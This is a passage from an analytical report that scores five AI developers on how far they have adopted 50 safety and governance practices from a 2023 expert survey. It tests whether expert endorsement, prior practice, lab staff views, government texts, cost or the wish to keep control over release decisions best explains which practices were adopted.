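All five developers have made public statements about the dangers of advanced AI, and even xAI's framework mentions loss of control. The surveyed experts also wanted developers to state the level of risk they would accept, and none has done so in a form that others could check. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. Anthropic comes closest because its Risk Reports must weigh a model's overall risk against its benefits, though they describe that risk in words such as "low".

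Executives' public statements may also be a poor guide to what their companies do. The institute's reviewers found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match those companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

The statement on hype received mild support. Of 51 respondents, 27 "somewhat" agreed, the largest share for that answer among the 50 statements. The statement's examples of hype were overstated results and attention-grabbing announcements, and OpenAI's "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra seems a clear case of the second. Other cases are less clear. A developer that warns the public about a model's hacking skills is disclosing a risk, as the survey's respondents wanted, but it is also advertising the model, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose matters more to the company.

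It is even harder to see whether developers review their research for potential harms. Some findings are dangerous, such as a drug discovery method that could help someone design a chemical weapon. If a review keeps a dangerous paper from being published, outsiders see no sign of the review. Developers also hold back research to protect trade secrets, so a missing paper doesn't prove that anyone considered its harms.

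### Adoption levels

Published documents, such as risk assessments, score 3 if an outside assessor has read and described them. The table's most flattering row for developers is the one on views about AGI risk, because they get credit for discussing risks without having to state an acceptable level.

Many of the scores of 1 for governance bodies come from the EU Code or the White House accord. Meta's 1 for internal audit is generous, since a team that checks controls is an audit team only if it is independent of management. Safety staffing scores 0 instead of "not observable" because companies could publish a headcount without revealing anything dangerous. Enterprise risk management scores 0 because the safety frameworks cover only selected catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues also found no central team coordinating all risk management at any of the five. California requires frameworks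 to explain how they use recognised standards, but this does not change the score because a company can comply by citing standards for testing or security.

| Practice | Endorsement mean | Position in 2023 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significant share of staff on safety | 1.69 | Not recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three named their safety teams when asked, but none of the five gave a headcount |
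| Harm review before publishing research | 1.69 | Not recorded | not observable | not observable | not observable | not observable | not observable | Research that a company withholds leaves no public trace |
| Publishing an alignment strategy | 1.50 | Labs had become more open about this | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Three have published strategies, though critics find them incomplete |
| Board risk committee | 1.39 | No lab seemed to have one | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | OpenAI describes a committee that can reverse decisions; the rest signed the accord |
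| Chief risk officer | 1.38 | No lab seemed to have one | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer; Meta's framework names a risk director; the rest have the EU Code duty |
| Statement on high-stakes decisions | 1.38 | Labs were less open about this than about alignment | 3 | 3 | 1, weakened | 3 | 1 | Three name their decision-makers; Google DeepMind removed the names of its councils; California requires frameworks to cover release decisions |
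| Publishing views on AGI risk | 1.37 | Labs had become more open about this | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | All discuss the risks; none states an acceptable level that outsiders could check |
| Internal audit | 1.29 | No lab seemed to have a team | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Four have the EU Code duty; Meta has only the accord |
| Avoiding hype | 1.18 | Not recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No developer appears to have made a commitment on this |
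| Enterprise risk management | 1.00 | Not recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Safety frameworks cover selected catastrophic risks, not the whole company |

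## Whether expert endorsement explains adoption

Developers have adopted most of the practices that respondents to the 2023 survey supported most strongly, and few of those they supported least. This pattern alone is weak evidence that expert opinion influenced the companies, because it would also appear if developers had already been following the popular practices or if governments had required them.

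### The ten most and ten least endorsed practices

Adding up the five developers' adoption levels gives each practice a total between 0 and 15.

| Most endorsed | Total | Least endorsed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 9 | Gradual scaling | 0 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 10 | Treating updates like new models | 8 |
| Third-party model audits | 11 | Registering large training runs | 0 |
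| Safety restrictions on use | 9 | Enterprise risk management | 0 |
| External red teaming | 10 | Treating internal deployments like external ones | 6 |
| Monitoring systems and their uses | 8 | Notifying a state actor before deployment | 9 |
| State-of-the-art alignment techniques | not observable | Notifying affected parties | 0 |
| Security incident response plan | 6 | Inter-lab scrutiny | 0 |
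| Post-deployment evaluations | 7 | Avoiding capability jumps | 0 |
| Reporting safety incidents | 8 | Notifying other labs | not observable |

Leaving out the practice in each group that outsiders can't observe, nine practices and 9 × 5 = 45 levels remain on each side. The averages are

78 / 45 = 1.73 for the most endorsed

23 / 45 = 0.51 for the least endorsed

The levels aren't evenly spaced, so an average is a rough summary. Counting the levels of 2 or higher avoids that problem and shows the same pattern. The count is 29 of 45 (64%) for the most endorsed practices and 8 of 45 (18%) for the least endorsed.

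The gap between the most and least endorsed practices nearly closes when only outside confirmation (level 3) counts. Four of 45 ratings (9%) reach that level for the most endorsed practices, and two of 45 (4%) do for the least endorsed. All six are for Anthropic or OpenAI, so outside confirmation depends more on the developer than on expert endorsement.

The 30 practices in between don't fit a steady trend either.

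| Rank by endorsement | Endorsement means | Average adoption | Levels of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | 1.72 to 1.90 | 78 / 45 = 1.73 | 4 |
| 11 to 20 | 1.49 to 1.69 | 48 / 45 = 1.07 | 3 |
| 21 to 30 | 1.35 to 1.48 | 79 / 42 = 1.88 | 16 |
| 31 to 40 | 1.18 to 1.34 | 56 / 47 = 1.19 | 5 |
| 41 to 50 | 0.44 to 1.16 | 23 / 45 = 0.51 | 2 |

Adoption is highest in the middle group, largely because of how the scale works. Four of its ten practices consist of publishing something, such as risk assessments or views on AGI risk, which is easy to confirm. Without those four, the group's average drops to 1.27 (28 / 22). Only the bottom ten practices clearly differ from the rest in adoption.

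Several practices do not fit this pattern. No developer is above level 0 on putting a significant share of staff on safety (1.69) or assessing risks before training (1.65), though experts rated both highly. Notifying a state actor ranked only 46th, with a mean of 0.90, but developers' levels for it total 9, the same as for pre-deployment risk assessment, which ranked first. Researcher access scored only 1.22 in the survey, but all five developers are at level 3.

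### Why the comparison is weak

Forty of the 50 endorsement means lie between 1.18 and 1.90, and their standard errors run from 0.05 to 0.18. Take incident reporting, which ranked 10th with a mean of 1.72 (standard error 0.09), and publishing internal risk assessments, which ranked 22nd with 1.43 (0.14). If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.09² + 0.14²) = 0.17

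The difference of 0.29 is about 1.7 standard errors, short of the two researchers usually look for. The same people rated both practices, so the true uncertainty is probably a little smaller. Still, practices twelve places apart are hard to distinguish, so the ranking can't predict much.

The 45 adoption observations are not independent, because the five companies watch each other and sign the same documents. If one government text covers a practice, several scores can rise together.

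The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two evaluators review the survey. Both rated it highly and found it valuable for policy, according to Pacchiardi and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025), which also disclosed a minor conflict of interest in one of the reviews. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) raised two problems that matter here.

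Safety-minded people were probably over-represented in the sample. More sceptics would have lowered some mean scores and spread them out, which would have made a comparison with adoption more informative. The reviewers' concern about the sample also covered lab staff, whose share is larger than the survey paper's demographic table suggests. Respondents could tick several sectors, so the table divides the 25 lab staff by 57 answers and gives 43.9%. Dividing by the 51 respondents gives 49%.

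Agreement with an abstract statement is a poor guide to what people would accept in practice. Reviewers asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or outside audits that significantly delayed a product. The survey can't answer this because its statements didn't mention any drawbacks. One reviewer also doubted that the results could support the paper's conclusion that labs need better risk management. That criticism is only partly fair, since the conclusion also relies on the authors' search for risk committees and audit teams at the labs.

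Schuett and colleagues deliberately kept the statements broad, as a starting point for others, and encouraged labs to compare their own practices with the list. That breadth makes it harder to use the statements to explain adoption, because METR staff working inside Anthropic and a short commissioned test can both count as what the experts wanted.

A later survey at least suggests that these priorities weren't peculiar to one questionnaire. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked experts to judge measures for reducing risks to society from general-purpose models, and they again singled out external scrutiny, proactive evaluation and transparency. These experts were also specialists in AI risk, so this sample too may have been unusually safety-minded.

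### Five explanations and what each predicts

The explanations below can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What should be visible if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Experts persuaded developers | Developers take up popular practices that none of them had before May 2023, and the experts' influence leaves a trail |
| Developers already did or planned these things | Practices that existed in early 2023 do much better than equally popular ones that didn't |
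| Lab staff shaped the results | Developers favour the practices that lab staff rated higher than other respondents did |
| Governments required it | Adoption follows official texts, even for unpopular practices |
| It was cheap or commercially useful | Developers neglect whatever costs time, money or secrets, even if experts loved it |

### What developers already did

Schuett and colleagues drew part of their list from practices that labs already followed or planned, and they recorded where labs stood on some practices at the time. At least one lab already followed, planned or recommended each of nine practices that have adoption scores. These were pre-deployment risk assessment, dangerous capability evaluations, model audits, red teaming, monitoring, bug bounties, customer checks, publishing an alignment strategy, and publishing views on AGI risk.

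For another eight practices, the authors found either nothing public or only a proposal. These were pre-training risk assessment, post-deployment evaluations, incident reporting, emergency plans, board risk committees, chief risk officers, internal audit and governance audits.

| Position in spring 2023 | Practices | Average endorsement | Average adoption in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed, planned or recommended by a lab | 9 | 1.65 | 85 / 45 = 1.89 |
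| No public sign, or only a proposal | 8 | 1.52 | 39 / 40 = 0.98 |

Respondents supported the two groups of practices almost equally, but adoption is nearly twice as high for the practices that labs were already considering. This is the strongest result in the comparison, which leaves out pausing and explaining high-stakes decisions because their position in 2023 was unclear. Adding both to the group with lower adoption raises its average adoption score only to 57 / 50 = 1.14.

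The dates also support this explanation, because some practices came before experts endorsed them. In 2022, OpenAI published best practices for deploying language models with the developers Cohere and AI21 Labs. It also commissioned the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to test GPT-4 for risky abilities, such as persuasion and long-term planning, before releasing the model in March 2023. One Unjournal reviewer made a similar point, that lab staff would naturally agree with statements taken from what labs do.

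However, prior practice can't explain how a safety measure spread from one developer to the others. OpenAI had just announced a bug bounty when the survey ran, and the survey's authors could find none at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Four of the five developers now have one. Competition, government pressure and expert advice could each have helped bug bounties spread.

### Whether experts persuaded developers

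If experts persuaded labs, the effect should be easiest to detect where they asked for something new. Schuett and colleagues singled out three areas in their advice to labs: model audits, dangerous capability evaluations and risk governance. OpenAI had already announced that it would commission audits, and three labs were working on evaluations, but no lab seemed to have the recommended governance bodies.

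The average adoption level is now 2.2 for model audits and 2.0 for evaluations. For the four governance practices (a board risk committee, a chief risk officer, internal audit and enterprise risk management), it is 0.85 (17/20). Even that average is generous, because 12 of the 17 points come from the EU Code of Practice or the White House accord. Developers followed the experts' advice where they were already moving toward the recommended practices.

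Experts did persuade developers of at least one important idea that wasn't on the survey's list, the safety framework. METR says it introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR has an interest in claiming the credit, but Schuett and colleagues had noted in May that ARC, whose evaluations team later became METR, was writing a standard for leading AI companies. A small group working directly with developers seems to have achieved more than broad agreement among experts did.

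Respondents' own suggestions included system cards and tracking how far models can automate AI research. The survey did not measure the other respondents' support for either practice. Four of the five developers now do both, which also suggests that a practice could spread without any measured endorsement.

### The survey's trail

The survey's documented influence is modest. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* describes the results as "shared widely among policymakers in the EU and UK" but names no document that used them. By contrast, it reports that negotiators on the EU AI Act had referred to a paper on open models, and that witnesses had cited one on regulating frontier AI before the US House and Senate. GovAI would probably have named a similar use of the survey if it had known of one by early 2024.

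The survey is most likely to have had influence in the United Kingdom. In 2023, GovAI wrote memos for British officials and lent staff to the government's technology department. That October, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out nine processes for developers to consider, and many of the details match the survey's statements. It recommends that developers assess risks before building a model, reassess them after further training, prepare to pause, inform governments before deployment and allow independent audits.

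There are good reasons not to credit the survey with too much influence on the officials' guidance. Many leading companies had already promised six of the nine processes in July 2023. Two of the nine, labelling AI-generated material and auditing training data, match none of the survey's 50 statements. The officials also included two practices that respondents had supported only weakly, notice to governments and repeated assessment of updated models, so they can't simply have picked the most popular ones. GovAI credits its seconded staff with adding "implementation capacity", which is a much smaller contribution than writing the guidance.

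The clearest citation of the survey is in an assessment of developers by Stelling and colleagues, who write that many of their 65 criteria include practices the survey found to have broad support. The criteria come mainly from other industries, so the survey is added support for a choice they had other reasons to make. The citation therefore shows the survey being used by people who assess developers.

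Stelling and colleagues argue that companies respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But the frameworks' low scores suggest that any such pressure had achieved little by October 2025.

Expert endorsement may also have influenced adoption through the people involved. At least 12 respondents worked at Google DeepMind or Anthropic when they answered. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, became the first executive director of the companies' Frontier Model Forum in October 2023. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. Gillian Hadfield advised on California's proposed standards. Former GovAI fellows have also gone to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

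These moves put supporters of the practices close to the decisions. They are poor evidence that the survey itself influenced those decisions, because the respondents presumably held their views before the survey. GovAI's head of partnerships had left for Anthropic in early 2023, around or before the time the survey was being prepared. The experts and the companies belonged to the same small community, where ideas could spread without a published paper.

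GovAI has kept working on the details the survey left open. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes research on how independent reviewers could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. This is close to the survey's statement on governance audits, a practice only Anthropic has committed to.

### Lab staff among the respondents

Lab staff were about half the sample, so the survey might partly have measured what developers were willing to do. If so, developers should have been more likely to adopt the practices that lab staff rated much higher than other respondents did.

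Lab staff's mean was at least 0.4 higher for six practices: inter-lab scrutiny, a board risk committee, publishing internal risk assessments, researcher access, avoiding capability jumps and background checks. It was at least 0.4 lower for another six: notifying a state actor, pausing, enterprise risk management, security standards, registering training runs and internal audit. The average adoption levels are

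38 / 29 = 1.31 for the six that lab staff preferred

29 / 30 = 0.97 for the six that other respondents preferred

The difference is in the predicted direction but depends entirely on researcher access, on which every developer scores 3. Without that practice, the first figure falls to 23 / 24 = 0.96. Lab staff also supported inter-lab scrutiny far more than other respondents did, but no developer has adopted it in the form the survey described.

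Pausing fits the explanation better. It tied with dangerous capability evaluations for the highest mean among respondents from outside the labs but ranked only 30th among lab staff. Four of the five developers later loosened their pause pledges, as one might have expected from the lab staff's lukewarm answers. But one case is weak evidence, and the respondents answered for themselves, so a safety researcher's answer can differ a lot from her chief executive's opinion.

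### Governments and laws

The scores of 1 are the best place to look for government influence, because they require only a written commitment. Of the 224 scores across all practices and developers, 66 are 1s. The count below groups them by the text each score is based on.

| Basis for the score | Scores of 1 |
| --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | 23 |
| California's SB 53 | 19 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 11 |
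| White House accord, 2026 | 5 |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 2 |
| The developer's own documents or conduct | 6 |

Governments wrote, negotiated or hosted the texts behind 60 of the 66 scores. They didn't necessarily cause all 60, because some developers may have made the same promises in their own documents. But the industry's minimum level of adoption would be much lower without those texts.

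Official texts also help explain why some practices that were unpopular among experts scored well. Four developers score 1 on treating internal deployments like external ones, but only because of California's law. Putting more staff on safety was far more popular, but no official text requires it and no developer scores above 0.

The timing of safety frameworks suggests that government pressure influenced some companies more than others. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind in the same month, and Meta and xAI in 2025. Government pressure is a plausible reason for the later frameworks, but it can't explain Anthropic's.

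Governments sometimes asked developers for information before asking them for promises. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, British officials encouraged developers to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names six that did, including four of the five developers scored here (all but xAI).

Legal duties explain much less about levels 2 and 3, where a developer has to describe what it did or someone else has to confirm it. It is also hard to tell whether the voluntary promises changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did to fulfil it and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies that signed earlier tend to score higher, but this could be because the promises take time to work or because the most careful companies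 signed first.

Legislators borrowed the safety framework from leading developers, so one effect of California's law was to make slower companies copy faster ones. Expert opinion could also have reached developers through the law, if officials read the research, and the evidence on the survey can't rule that out.

### Cost and commercial value

Some of the most widely adopted practices require little sacrifice from developers. Giving researchers API access lets them use a product that the developer already sells. Keeping a model behind an API protects the company's investment as well as the public, and a security certificate helps win corporate customers. Publishing a statement on AGI risk takes a few days of writing.

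Some of the neglected practices could put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. It could lose its position by limiting the growth of its training runs or waiting for rivals to catch up, and it could reveal its plans by registering a training run in advance.

Cost does not explain which practices developers adopted. They have done little about appointing chief risk officers and internal auditors, which would cost little for a company that spends billions on computing, or about publishing staff headcounts, which would cost almost nothing. Yet OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and uses significant computing power to monitor what Astra does for customers, and Anthropic is holding back its next training run. These measures are costly, even if the companies took them partly to avoid a damaging incident.

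Once a developer has adopted a practice, an observer can usually find some way in which it was good for business, so a fair test would require estimating each practice's cost before looking at who had adopted it. The Unjournal's question about delayed products would have been a useful start, because it would have shown which practices experts still wanted despite the delays.

### Keeping the release decision

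A narrower commercial motive is to keep control over what to train and release. Developers may accept tests, reports and visitors as long as they still make those decisions.

Seven of the survey's practices would bind executives to a rule or give someone independent a standing check on them. They are pausing, gradual scaling, avoiding capability jumps, a board risk committee, a chief risk officer, internal audit and governance audits. Their average adoption compares with that of all the other scored practices as follows:

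25 / 35 = 0.71 for the seven practices

259 / 189 = 1.37 for the rest

Fifteen of the 25 points come from the Seoul commitments, the EU Code or the White House accord, so developers did even less on their own initiative. The comparison was made after the scores were known, when it is easy to find a grouping that fits them.

Developers' use of outside testers also fits this pattern. Third-party model audits have one of the highest totals in the survey's top ten, at 11, but OpenAI itself decided the overall risk ratings for GPT-5.5. METR can publish findings about Anthropic that the company dislikes, but it can't stop a release. Even the British guidance let developers decide which of its processes applied to them.

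The counterexamples vary in strength. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the leadership's release decisions, which is a real transfer of power on paper. Four developers signed the EU Code's safety chapter, which generally requires independent testing before release, though a bad result doesn't automatically block the release. Dario Amodei has proposed an authority that could stop Anthropic's training runs, but it would also bind competitors, so his proposal is weaker evidence that a developer would give up control when its competitors don't. The US government's order to suspend Fable 5 took the decision away from Anthropic, but Anthropic hadn't volunteered for that.

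Other cases count more strongly against the idea, because developers have also neglected practices that would not reduce their control. A company could assess the risks of a training run and still go ahead. It could publish the size of its safety team or promise to avoid hype without giving anyone a veto. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI could check their customers' identities and still decide whom to serve.

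Fear of liability might explain the missing pre-training assessments, since a warning written before a training run could be used against the developer in court. It explains the missing headcounts less well. Some of these gaps may exist only because nobody outside the companies has pressed hard for the information.

The clearest evidence against the idea would be a board, risk officer or outside evaluator stopping a model against the chief executive's wishes. No developer has reported such a case.
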